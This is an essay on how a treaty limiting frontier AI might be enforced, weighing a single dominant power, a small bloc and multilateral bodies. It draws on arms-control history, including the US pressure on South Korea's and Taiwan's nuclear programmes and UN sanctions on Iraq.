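# Enforcing AI agreements through one dominant power, a small bloc or multilateral bodies

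## What enforcing an agreement requires and who can supply it

Enforcing an international agreement means penalising states that break its rules or refuse to accept them, so that breaking the rules leaves a state worse off. Police and courts do this within a country, but no comparable authority exists between states, so other states have to do it, either alone, in groups or through organisations they have founded. Researchers, campaigners and former world leaders have proposed treaties to limit frontier artificial intelligence (AI), meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time. Some of these treaties would ban the development of superintelligence, AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. No binding limit on frontier AI exists today, so the evidence on how governments might enforce one comes from treaties about weapons, trade and the environment.

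A hegemon is one state strong enough to enforce a rule largely by itself. A small bloc is a few states that can enforce a rule together but must agree to do so. A multilateral body is an organisation in which many states decide by agreed procedure, such as the UN Security Council or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Middle powers have economic or diplomatic weight but cannot match the United States or China in frontier AI. They could join a bloc or vote in a multilateral body but could not act as a hegemon.

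Verification means finding out whether a state is keeping to a rule, which comes before enforcement and does not replace it. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) illustrates the difference with the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, whose parties built warships well above the sizes they announced. American officials missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics held them back from responding to the ones they knew about. The strategist Fred Iklé raised this problem in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?"

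A defector is a state that has joined an agreement and breaks it, openly or in secret. A holdout never joined and has no legal duty under the agreement, since international law binds states only with their own consent (Chayes and Chayes, 1993, *On Compliance*). The other parties can hold a defector to its promise, and the law of treaties lets them suspend their own obligations after a serious breach. They can only put pressure on a holdout. A defector can also lawfully become a holdout if the agreement allows it to withdraw. The arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, for example, let either side withdraw at short notice if extraordinary events jeopardised its supreme interests.

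### From violation to penalty

Enforcing an agreement takes five steps. Someone has to detect a violation, attribute it to a government, decide that it calls for a response, impose a penalty, and sustain the penalty until the violator gives way.

Two governments can go through the whole sequence without an organisation between them, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The 1972 treaty on anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems allowed early-warning radars only along the edge of each country's territory, facing outward. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointed across Siberia. Detecting it did not settle the dispute, because Soviet officials maintained that it tracked objects in space, which the treaty permitted. Chayes and Chayes recount that the two sides argued for years and that the United States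 tied progress on future arms agreements to the outcome. The United States stayed in the treaty throughout, and the Soviet government finally admitted the breach and agreed to eliminate the radar.

A multilateral body can detect violations itself if governments admit its inspectors. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals for new AI organisations, name the IAEA as the most prominent model for this work. Inspectors can often attribute a violation too, at least when the suspect site belongs to the state. If a private company or a foreign intermediary was responsible, inspectors are likely to need intelligence, customs data and company records that only governments hold.

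A body's power to decide depends on its voting rules. A permanent member of the Security Council can veto a penalty. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the trade treaty that preceded the World Trade Organization (WTO), the accused state could block the ruling against it, and the parties authorised sanctions only once. The founders of the WTO reversed the rule, so that a ruling and the permission to retaliate would take effect unless the members rejected them unanimously. A snapback clause likewise restores earlier sanctions unless the Security Council votes to keep them lifted, so a veto cannot block their return.

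Multilateral bodies have few means of imposing penalties themselves. They control their own meetings, votes and technical aid, which can be enough for a small matter. In 1989 Japan considered opting out of a ban on the ivory trade, as the endangered-species convention allowed. The other parties threatened not to hold their next conference in Kyoto, and Japan accepted the ban, though the United States had also hinted at trade sanctions. Heavier penalties are imposed by states. The WTO, for example, authorises the injured country to raise its own tariffs. Proposals for AI divide the work in the same way. In one by Robert Trager and others, described by Maas and Villalobos, an international organisation would certify countries' AI oversight, and states would impose trade barriers on uncertified countries.

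States' enforcement tools include export controls, which require government permission to send specified goods, software or technology to foreigners, and secondary sanctions, which penalize firms or banks of third countries for dealing with a sanctioned state. Both work best at a chokepoint, a stage in a supply chain or payment network that others must pass through and that few states control. Controlling a chokepoint gives a state leverage, the ability to obtain concessions from another state by threatening to withhold something it needs. The state with leverage could also demand concessions unrelated to the violation that first justified the threat.

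A government with such means can act without waiting for an organisation. After years of failed appeals in the International Whaling Commission, an American threat of trade sanctions brought Japan into a temporary whaling moratorium. Between 1974 and 1994 the United States imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half of the cases it took to GATT, regardless of what GATT did about them. Chayes and Chayes would weigh the gain in compliance against the damage to agreed procedure. Keeping a penalty in place is also up to states, because exporters who lose sales and allies who lose a supplier press governments to end it.

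### The cost of punishing

Punishing a violator is a public good. The punisher bears the cost, but every state that the rule protects benefits, whether or not it contributed. Suppose, for illustration, that stopping a violator is worth 100 units to the world and costs 15, and that states share the benefit in proportion to the size of their economies.

| Who enforces | Benefit to each | Cost to each | Net gain to each | If one state leaves |
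|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state with a 30% share | 30 | 15 | 15 | Enforcement ends |
| One state with a 10% share | 10 | 15 | −5 | It never starts |
| Two states with 10% each | 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 | The other would lose 5, so enforcement ends |
| Three states with 10% each | 10 | 5 | 5 | The other two still gain 2.5 each and can go on |

The state with a 30% share acts alone, and the rest of the world receives 70 units without contributing. In a world of ten equal states, nobody acts alone, although every one of them would be better off if somebody did. If two of them split the cost, each gains 2.5 units, so neither has a reason to leave. But a violator could detach one partner by offering it more than 2.5 units, and the arrangement would end if the total cost rose from 15 to above 20. The large state would continue until the cost reached 30.

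Adding a third member to the bloc makes enforcement more robust but gives each member more reason to leave. As long as the other two keep enforcing the agreement, a member gains 5 by staying and 10 by leaving. If two members leave at once for this reason, the third stops enforcing too.

Chayes and Chayes think that scholars have overestimated this free-rider problem. They cite the economist Mancur Olson, who recognised that a state or group will keep contributing whatever the others do if it gains more than it loses by contributing. The first row of the table supports their view. The second shows how much enforcement depends on having such a state or group. The numbers leave out the violator's ability to retaliate, which would increase the losses of whoever acts first.

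### Hegemons, small groups and institutions

In 1973 the economist Charles Kindleberger applied this reasoning to the world economy. He argued that economic stability is a public good that states will undersupply unless a dominant state has both the interest and the ability to provide it. This idea became known as hegemonic stability theory. *The demand for international regimes* (Keohane, 1982) defined it as the view that concentration of power in one dominant state favours the growth of strong international rules. The evidence came chiefly from two periods of open trade and finance, under Britain in the late nineteenth century and under the United States in the mid-twentieth. Two cases are limited evidence for a general law, and neither involved a ban on a technology.

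Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, separated a benevolent strand of the theory from a coercive one. In the example, a benevolent hegemon pays the 15 units itself and lets the others benefit without contributing, while a coercive one makes the others pay. Because the others would gain 70 units in total, a coercive hegemon could collect far more than its costs. The political scientist John Conybeare argued in 1984 that a hegemon may have the strongest incentive to exploit weaker states. Others replied that concern for its long-run reputation could restrain it.

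Weaker or rival states have to guess which sort of hegemon they face, and their guess can cause an agreement to fail. After the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international organisation would have controlled fissionable raw materials and held a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The plan failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, reports one explanation, which is that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance.

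Snidal also challenged two premises shared by both strands of the theory, that the matter at stake is a public good and that states cannot act collectively. If a few states can act collectively, a small group may take the hegemon's place, as the pair and the trio do in the table. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* (Bailin, 2000) adds that a group of great powers may jointly have a hegemon's resources and worldwide interests but still needs an institutional arrangement that shapes its members' behaviour and makes collaboration possible. The two-state bloc's thin margin suggests why, since each partner wants to know that the other is contributing its 7.5 units, and a standing arrangement can provide that information.

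In his 1984 book *After Hegemony*, Keohane accepted that a dominant power makes institutions easier to found, but argued that cooperation can survive that power's decline. States that expect to deal with each other again can punish cheating by refusing to cooperate later, and institutions make this easier by recording who kept to the rules and sparing governments from negotiating afresh. On this view, a hegemon that shrinks from 30% to 10% of the world economy could leave behind the records and habits that two medium-sized states need to share the expense of enforcement. These would help the two states agree, but would not give them a chokepoint that neither controls.

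### The dispute over whether enforcement matters

All of this presumes that states would cheat if nobody punished them. Realists, who explain the conduct of states by power and interest, have generally thought so. According to *Compliance with International Agreements* (Simmons, 1998), their dominance after the Second World War pushed the study of compliance to the margins. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes assumed instead that governments tend to do what they have signed. They conceded that nobody can prove either assumption from data, but argued that theirs is more useful for improving compliance.

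Chayes and Chayes argue that most breaches have causes other than calculated cheating. Treaty language is often unclear, and governments act where the rules are ambiguous. GATT forbade import quotas, for example, so American trade lawyers devised an arrangement by which Japanese steelmakers "voluntarily" limited their sales. Some states lack the capacity to comply. Four years after the signing of the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, only about half its members had fully reported their consumption, and most of the others were developing countries without the necessary expertise. Large social and economic changes also take time. Chayes and Chayes therefore favor clearer procedures for disputes, technical and financial help, openness about what each state is doing, and persistent argument, with coercion reserved for egregious cases.

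Downs and colleagues called this the managerial school. They accepted its finding that compliance is generally high but denied that it proves much, because governments choose treaties they expect to keep. Similarly, a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals may make no more mistakes than before because it has switched to easier pieces. The measure that matters is depth of cooperation, which is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms froze launchers of intercontinental missiles at roughly their existing number. Its successor, SALT II, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Neither superpower had much to gain by breaking such terms.

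Their model of a tariff treaty quantifies how much punishment deeper cuts require. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree on equal cuts. If one cheats, both return to high tariffs for a set number of periods, and each country values a period at 95 percent of the one before. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent needs a threat of only two periods of punishment. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the threatened punishment has to last longer. Even a threat to end cooperation forever can support a cut of no more than about 37 percent. The violator must also lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained by cheating, regardless of how much the other party suffered.

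Both schools cite the rules against oil pollution by tankers as evidence for their view. From 1954 to 1978, the treaties limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea. Inspectors could hardly measure this, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and compliance was nearly perfect. Chayes and Chayes attribute this to the new rule being easy for shipping authorities to monitor. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could now detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The two explanations are compatible, since easy detection made it practical to impose a heavy penalty.

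The critics' case also has gaps. The treaties that eliminated intermediate-range missiles and cut strategic warheads by 40 percent were deep and had no enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet system, whose behaviour would be the basis for comparison, was collapsing at the time, which is plausible but hard to test. States may also expect punishment even when a treaty has no penalty clause. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai reads the critics' evidence as showing that this expectation helped hold some US–Soviet agreements together. The critics do establish that a good record under shallow treaties doesn't show how well a deep one would work.

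### Where a limit on frontier AI would fall

A limit on frontier AI would be a deep treaty because it would restrict systems that governments and companies are competing to build. A state that secretly went ahead could expect military and economic advantages over those that stopped. Chayes and Chayes themselves expect stricter standards where national security is at stake. They add that the superpowers tolerated marginal violations because these did not threaten the basic bargain. One misplaced radar did not change the strategic balance, but one hidden training run might, depending on how large a lead it could yield. Nobody can say with confidence how large that lead would be.

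The managerial school's concerns about state capacity and unclear terms would also apply to AI agreements. A ban on atmospheric nuclear tests restricts something only governments do, but private companies build most frontier AI, so each state would have to license and inspect its own firms. Even capable governments do this imperfectly. Inspectors in Iraq found that its nuclear weapons programme had drawn on suppliers in the United States and West Germany. Unclear terms would be even harder to manage. When the Reagan administration tested components for missile defence, a Pentagon legal unit judged each test against secret rules, often relying on design limits that outsiders might not be able to observe. A treaty that capped an AI system's capabilities but left its developer to measure them would encourage the same practice.

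McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, conclude that the United States should accept no binding limits. They argue that states cheat when their security or prosperity is in danger, and that monitoring would require access to models, data and code that no competitor would grant. Their objection to monitoring is serious, and penalties cannot meet it, because a state can't be punished for a violation nobody detects. But they overstate the problem of cheating when they write that such agreements will never bind illiberal nations, since the Soviet government gave up the Krasnoyarsk radar under pressure. If cheating is the danger, the size and credibility of the penalty determine whether states comply, as Downs and colleagues conclude.

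Their work also suggests that one way to design a deep agreement is to admit only states that will seldom need to break the rules, and let those few set and enforce a stricter standard. For AI, this favors a hegemon or a small bloc. But Hatz notes that proposals for clubs of technologically advanced states risk dividing the world more sharply into insiders and outsiders. Each excluded state is another holdout, over which the members may have leverage but no legal claim.

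## How the United States stopped the nuclear weapons programmes of South Korea and Taiwan

In the 1970s and 1980s the United States made South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on it for their defence, give up secret work towards nuclear weapons. Canada, France and the IAEA helped, but the United States chose when to act and applied most of the pressure. The two cases come close to enforcement by a single dominant power acting alone, but the conditions were easy, because both governments bought arms, reactors and reactor fuel from the United States, which was threatening them.

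A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing chemically separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Both techniques have civilian uses. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, forbids most of its members from making nuclear weapons but lets them enrich and reprocess under IAEA inspection. The United States was therefore enforcing a stricter rule than the treaty's when it told South Korea not to reprocess at all.

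### South Korea's French reprocessing plant

In 1970 President Nixon decided to withdraw one of the two American divisions in South Korea, about 20,000 of some 61,000 troops. South Korean soldiers were fighting beside the Americans in Vietnam, and President Park Chung-hee had expected this to prevent such cuts. *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka, 2018) argues that the withdrawal prompted Park's interest in a bomb. North Korea had threatened the South for years without prompting that interest, and the United States did not reduce the number of nuclear weapons it kept in South Korea. *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* (Hayes and Moon, 2011) puts more weight on Nixon's opening to China in 1971. In both accounts, Park feared that the United States would abandon him.

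South Korea's programme was small. Hayes and Moon, drawing on a 1978 CIA study, recount that one physicist and an explosives technician began working on a weapon design in 1972, and that Park authorised a larger effort, code-named Project 890, in December 1974. About fifty people worked on warheads and, by mid-1976, more than 250 worked on missiles. The CIA thought the warhead team was quarrelsome and technically incompetent.

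South Korea also needed foreign equipment to obtain plutonium. It negotiated with France for a reprocessing plant, with Belgium for a plant to make fuel from plutonium and uranium, and with Canada for a research reactor of the type that had produced the plutonium for India's nuclear test in May 1974. Korean officials called the French plant a training laboratory. American officials replied that it could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of uninterrupted operation, enough for about three Nagasaki-type bombs.

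The United States discovered the programme through these purchases. Burr (2017), in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*, reconstructs the discovery from declassified telegrams. In July 1974 the American embassy in Seoul had little more than a "visceral feeling" that senior defence planners wanted a bomb. Canada's ambassador then told the Americans that South Korea was eager to buy a research reactor. A French diplomat confirmed the reprocessing deal to Fred Iklé, the director of the US arms control agency, who had asked in 1961 what should follow the detection of a violation. By January 1975 American intelligence had concluded that South Korea could have nuclear weapons within ten years. Inspectors could not have found the French reprocessing plant, because South Korea had not built it yet.

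The United States approached the other suppliers before it confronted South Korea. France said it would accept a cancellation if the French firm Saint-Gobain recovered its costs. Canada shared the American concern and had already made South Korea's ratification of the NPT a condition of selling it power reactors. When South Korea ratified in April 1975, it went from being a holdout to being a potential defector. According to the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, its government did not regard ratification as the end of its military nuclear work.

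In the late summer of 1975 the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, asked the South Korean government to cancel the French contract. The acting foreign minister refused in September and again in October. Korean officials objected that Japan was acquiring a much larger French plant without American opposition. Sneider answered that Japan did not face North Korea across a demilitarised zone. The State Department's bureau for scientific affairs also questioned how far the United States could legitimately press a treaty member to give up a small plant with a plausible peaceful use.

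In November 1975 Philip Habib and Winston Lord, two senior State Department officials, sent Secretary of State Henry Kissinger a proposal for stronger threats against South Korea. Their memorandum, *Korean Reprocessing* (Habib and Lord, 1975), specifies in unusual detail what the United States should threaten to withhold.

| What South Korea received | How Habib and Lord proposed to use it |
|---|---|
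| Export credit | Threaten to withdraw a request to Congress for $249 million in credits for the Kori-2 power reactor |
| Permission to reprocess American fuel | Refuse it |
| Future nuclear cooperation | Warn that it could suffer seriously |
| Reactor fuel under existing contracts | Make no threat |
| Troops and security guarantees | Make no threat |

Habib and Lord suspected that South Korea was bluffing and that its leaders thought the United States was bluffing too. They also recognised that the United States had less leverage if South Korea could buy reactors elsewhere, and French firms were already discussing a sale. Kissinger approved the tougher line in December. A State Department telegram told Sneider to put the choice directly to Park if necessary, and to prevent South Korea from using the talks to extract new American commitments. Sneider went further than the November proposal.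 According to Lanoszka, he asked a Korean official whether the country would jeopardise American technology, credit and a "vital partnership" that included security.

In January 1976 Park ended the negotiations with France, and in December he suspended Project 890. Canada broke off the talks about the research reactor, and plans for the Belgian plant also fell through. Kissinger agreed with Canada's foreign minister that the three allies had delivered a "knockout blow", as History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* reports.

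It is unclear how much of this was due to the threats. The CIA believed that slow progress and the lack of an immediate need for a bomb made Park more willing to stop. Hayes and Moon attribute his retreat mainly to American reassurance. The Ford administration put off further troop cuts, and after North Korean soldiers killed two American officers in August 1976, it sent warships and bombers to the peninsula. Lanoszka emphasises South Korea's need for energy. The country's dependence on imported fuel had risen from under 10 percent to over 50 percent by the early 1970s, and it wanted nuclear power as a substitute, but the United States dominated the reactor and uranium markets. These explanations are compatible, because the threats gave Park more to lose by continuing the programme while the reassurance weakened his motive for it.

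Stopping one purchase had taken about a year of diplomacy, but keeping the programme stopped took much longer because South Korea was still interested in nuclear weapons. In January 1977 President Carter ordered the withdrawal of an American infantry division and the nuclear weapons stationed with it, a plan he later dropped. Korean researchers tried to keep the nuclear option open, and missile work resumed in September 1977. In the early 1980s South Korean scientists broke safeguards agreements by conducting plutonium research.

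### Taiwan's pledge and its second attempt

Taiwan began pursuing nuclear weapons after China tested its first bomb in 1964. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents, the United States and the IAEA acted in the late 1960s, the mid-1970s and the late 1980s to keep Taiwan from acquiring the technology.

Inspectors contributed more in Taiwan than in South Korea. By 1976 the IAEA had discovered Taiwanese attempts to produce weapons-grade plutonium and enrich uranium, according to The Diplomat's *Declassified US Attempts to Rein In Chiang Ching-kuo's Nuclear Ambitions* (2016). In September of that year Taiwan's leader, Chiang Ching-kuo, promised the United States that Taiwan would not develop facilities to reprocess spent fuel. The Carter administration then had to check that he was keeping his word. Burr's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during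 1970s* (2007) describes Taiwan as a dependent ally that tried hard to resist American demands and kept American officials uncertain.

The second attempt came when Taiwan's position was weaker. The United States transferred diplomatic recognition to China in 1979, and its defence treaty with Taiwan ended a year later. Taiwan still relied on American arms and ran American-designed power reactors. It nevertheless continued its secret nuclear work, which the CIA followed through Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, one of the programme's leading engineers. Chang defected to the United States in January 1988. According to Cheung's *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*, Chang's intelligence led the United States to press for the programme's closure.

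By March 1988 Taiwan had stopped building a secret plant that could have separated plutonium and had shut down a large reactor, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). The *New York Times* also reported that the plant would have broken Taiwan's commitments to the United States. Taiwan's government denied that it had planned to make nuclear weapons.

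South Korea tried to buy its plant abroad, so its suppliers could expose it and refuse to sell. Taiwan was building its plant at home, so an informant mattered more. The same difference would affect how a limit on AI is enforced. If a government has to import chips for a forbidden training run, the sellers will know about its orders and can refuse the next one. If it already owns the chips, other states may learn of the run only from someone inside the project.

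### Which states respond to a threat

Taiwan and South Korea both gave way, but sanctions have often failed against states already building a bomb. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, explains this as a selection effect. States that expect and fear sanctions never start a programme, so they aren't counted as successes. The states that do start one are those least likely to be moved by sanctions. For example, if ten governments consider a bomb, the threat of sanctions dissuades eight, and the other two continue despite sanctions, the visible success rate is zero even though the policy has prevented eight programmes.

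In Miller's account, the threat of sanctions became credible in the late 1970s, when Congress wrote them into law and the United States began to use them regularly. Since then, sanctions have deterred new programmes but have not halted ongoing ones. According to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since. In his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller (2014) compares states by their dependence on the United States and finds that dependent states have been less likely to pursue nuclear weapons since the sanctions policies began.

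The fall in new programmes alone would be weak evidence that American threats worked. Over the same decades, NPT membership was growing, suppliers were tightening their export rules, and the United States and the Soviet Union both backed the treaty. These changes affected states whether or not they depended on the United States, so American threats are a better explanation if restraint is concentrated among the states that did. American protection could also explain that pattern, because the countries most exposed to American sanctions often received it and had less need for a bomb.

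Under an exception to the thesis, a credible threat can stop a programme already under way if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the likelihood of sanctions. South Korea fits this well, since American officials believed in 1975 that its leaders expected the United States to back down. Taiwan is harder to explain because it tried again in the 1980s, despite depending on the United States and having already faced American pressure once. Its leaders may have underestimated the chance of discovery more than the penalty. Deterrence requires a government to expect to be caught, and dependence on the United States cannot ensure that.

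Lanoszka doubts that other governments learned much from the two cases. The United States applied the pressure quietly, to avoid alarming China and Japan, so it is unclear how many governments drew a lesson from it. The later sanctions laws were public, which makes them a more plausible deterrent than the secret diplomacy of 1975.

Scholars also disagree about whether the patron should threaten to abandon its ally. Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, a study of West Germany's interest in nuclear weapons from 1954 to 1969, argues that security guarantees may not be enough to restrain an ally, and that the patron may also need to threaten it with military abandonment. Lanoszka replies that fear of abandonment is what drives allies to seek nuclear weapons, so the threat should make them want the weapons more. He thinks the ally's economic and technological dependence gives the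 patron better leverage.

Timing partly reconciles the two arguments. An ally that loses its protection needs years to build a bomb to replace it. By the American estimate of January 1975, South Korea might have faced North Korea alone for most of a decade. A government in that position has good reason to give in if it believes that doing so will preserve the protection. If it already expects the patron to leave, as Park did after 1970, it has less to lose by refusing. The American approach in 1975 reflected both arguments, since officials first proposed to withhold credit and brought up the wider partnership only after repeated refusals.

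For an AI agreement, these findings apply best to states in South Korea's position. The United States could put similar pressure on allies that buy advanced chips from American firms and rely on American security guarantees. It could not threaten to withdraw protection from China, its main competitor in frontier AI, because it provides none. Habib and Lord's point about alternative suppliers would apply even to dependent states, since a second source of chips would weaken the American threat, as French reactors might have done.

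### Exceptions for Pakistan and India

South Korean officials complained in 1975 that the United States was treating Japan more leniently. Later US administrations made much larger exceptions for states that never joined the NPT.

In 1979 the Carter administration cut off aid to Pakistan over its enrichment programme. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and Pakistan became the main route for American weapons to the Afghan resistance. In 1981 Congress allowed the president to waive the sanctions, and the Reagan administration began a six-year aid package worth $3.2 billion. The Pressler Amendment of 1985 made further aid depend on the president certifying each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device. Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush certified this until 1990, by which time Soviet troops had left Afghanistan. The aid then stopped. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons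 in 1998.

India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and tested again in 1998. The first test led the main nuclear exporters to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which later required customers to accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities. In September 2008 the group exempted India from this requirement at the urging of the George W. Bush administration, which wanted a closer partnership with India, partly as a counterweight to China. India opened its civilian plants to inspectors but kept its military ones closed.

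In the 1980s, the United States chose not to press Pakistan over its nuclear programme, even though Pakistan depended on American money and arms, because it needed Pakistan's help with the Afghan war. Lanoszka concludes that American interest in nonproliferation has varied with other aims. A theory that dependence deters countries from forbidden programmes must therefore account for the enforcer's own needs. A government considering such a programme can estimate how much the enforcer needs it as a partner, and can try to make itself more useful before it is caught. Under an AI agreement with one enforcer, a country that hosted data centres or bases might expect similar leniency.

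### The consent rule after 1976

South Korea never bought the French plant, but the United States has kept a say in South Korea's nuclear industry through the two countries' civil nuclear cooperation agreement, often called a 123 Agreement after the section of American law that requires one. In 1975, before confronting Seoul about the plant, the State Department set out to establish that the agreement let the United States veto the reprocessing of fuel from American-supplied reactors. South Korea accepted this interpretation within weeks.

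A revised agreement in 2015 loosened the terms. *Expanding US-ROK Nuclear Cooperation* (Park, 2025) calls it a paradigm shift from the one-sided provisions of the 1974 agreement. The new agreement recognised South Korean research on pyroprocessing, a method of treating spent fuel with molten salt, and authorised South Korea to send spent fuel abroad for reprocessing. But South Korea still needs American consent to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel covered by the pact, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea*.

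In November 2025 this old restriction became part of a much wider bargain. According to *Seoul's deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington* (Ji, 2026), a joint fact sheet combined $350 billion of South Korean investment in the United States with lower American tariffs, support for South Korean nuclear-powered submarines, and a path towards civilian enrichment and reprocessing. The two governments have treated these commitments as connected, although they are not legally conditional on one another.

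The first round of security talks took place in June 2026. The Korea Times' *Korea expects faster progress in security talks with US following investment announcement* (2026) reported that the second was due in July, but that by 1 October the governments had not set a date. A South Korean vice foreign minister told lawmakers that investment was "closely linked to security matters". By November, Ji writes, the presidential National Security Office had acknowledged that delays in investment projects were holding up the security discussions. Relief from the veto that Washington had insisted on to stop a bomb had become one of South Korea's aims in a negotiation about tariffs and investment.

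South Korea also has leverage, because the United States wants to quadruple its nuclear power capacity by 2050 and lacks enough experienced builders. In October 2026 an American official in Seoul described Korean companies' participation as "almost mandatory" (Park, *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*, 2026). The official saw room for cooperation on enrichment and reprocessing but said many issues remained. South Korea has also told the IAEA that it wants to discuss safeguards for submarine fuel (The Korea Times, *Time to turn ROK-US agreement into action*, 2026), though it has yet to secure the fuel.

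Most of the evidence suggests that this leverage came from the alliance rather than from enforcement, and that the campaign of 1975 only drew on a dependence that already existed. The United States had stationed troops in South Korea since the 1950s, supplied its first reactors and financed much of its industry. The nuclear agreement also predates the confrontation over the French plant. Washington could threaten to withhold credit because South Korea already wanted it, and the present link between security and investment depends as much on American tariffs and troops as on the nuclear veto.

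But the alliance alone does not explain the veto, because Japan is also an American ally and has both enrichment and reprocessing plants. The two cases differ partly because Japan's nuclear industry was larger and started earlier, but also because the United States chose to press South Korea and got it to agree to a disputed interpretation. Through enforcement, the United States turned South Korea's general dependence into a specific right of refusal, which has lasted half a century. In Taiwan, the restrictions outlived the formal alliance. Seventeen years after the defence treaty ended, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* (1997) described American and IAEA constraints on Taiwan's nuclear programme as still critical.

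## Enforcement through the UN Security Council in Iraq and North Korea

The United States could stop South Korea's and Taiwan's nuclear weapons programmes largely by itself because both governments depended on it. Iraq and North Korea did not, so other states worked through the UN Security Council, which can require every UN member to impose sanctions on a country. In Iraq, inspectors dismantled nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, but the United States and Britain later invaded without the Council's approval. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite ten rounds of sanctions, and China and Russia vetoed an eleventh round in 2022.

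### From the inspectors to the Council

Under the IAEA's statute, inspectors must report non-compliance to the director-general, who must report it to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. If the Board agrees that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, it must inform all IAEA members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The procedure is automatic in theory, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* explains, but the governments on the Board decide what counts as non-compliance. When South Korea admitted in 2004 that its scientists had secretly separated plutonium and enriched uranium, the Board expressed serious concern but did not find the country non-compliant. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted only six cases of non-compliance up to 2022: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria.

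No state has a veto on the IAEA's Board. States with advanced nuclear technology hold 13 seats, and the IAEA's members elect the other 22 (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). In September 2026 the Board voted to report Iran to the Council again, although Russia and China voted against it (Al-Monitor, 2026).

Five of the Security Council's 15 members are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the other ten serve two-year terms. Once the Council determines that a situation threatens international peace, Chapter VII of the UN Charter lets it authorise force or order economic sanctions, which bind all UN members. A decision needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on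 sanctions, so a permanent member can veto sanctions against itself.

States carry out the Council's penalties, as they do for other multilateral bodies. Almost every measure on the UN's list for North Korea requires member states to stop a trade, freeze an account or turn away a ship. A committee of all 15 Council members oversees these measures. It works by consensus, so even a temporary member can keep a firm or a vessel off the sanctions list.

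### Iraq under inspection

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Four days later the Council banned almost all trade with Iraq, and in November it authorised member states to use force. The Soviet Union, which had long supplied Iraq with arms, voted in favour. A coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqi army out in February 1991.

Resolution 687, adopted that April, set the terms of the ceasefire. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and any material it could use in a nuclear weapon. The IAEA would deal with the nuclear programme, and a new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) would deal with the other weapons. The ban on Iraqi exports, chiefly oil, would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had done all this.

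IAEA inspectors had visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites throughout the 1980s without discovering a weapons programme. After the war they had the right to go anywhere, and they found that Iraq had been secretly enriching uranium by several methods. Iraqi officials resisted the inspectors. In June 1991 soldiers fired warning shots while inspectors photographed trucks loaded with enrichment equipment. In September Iraqi forces surrounded another team in a Baghdad car park for four days because it had found documents on bomb design, but the team kept the documents.

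UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agent. Biological weapons took longer to uncover. Iraq admitted making biological agents only in July 1995, when it could not explain what had happened to tonnes of imported bacterial growth medium. The next month Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of President Saddam Hussein who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then handed over hundreds of thousands of pages of records and also admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. UNSCOM had the main production plant demolished in 1996.

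The sanctions that backed these inspections lasted almost 13 years and did great harm to Iraqi civilians. Iraq had paid for most of its imports with oil. It turned down the Council's early offers to let it sell oil for food and medicine, and accepted such a programme only in 1996. In 1999 UNICEF, the UN children's agency, reported from surveys that the death rate of children under five in central and southern Iraq had risen from 56 per 1,000 births in the late 1980s to 131 in the late 1990s. UNICEF calculated that half a million fewer children would have died if the death rate had kept falling as it did in the 1980s.

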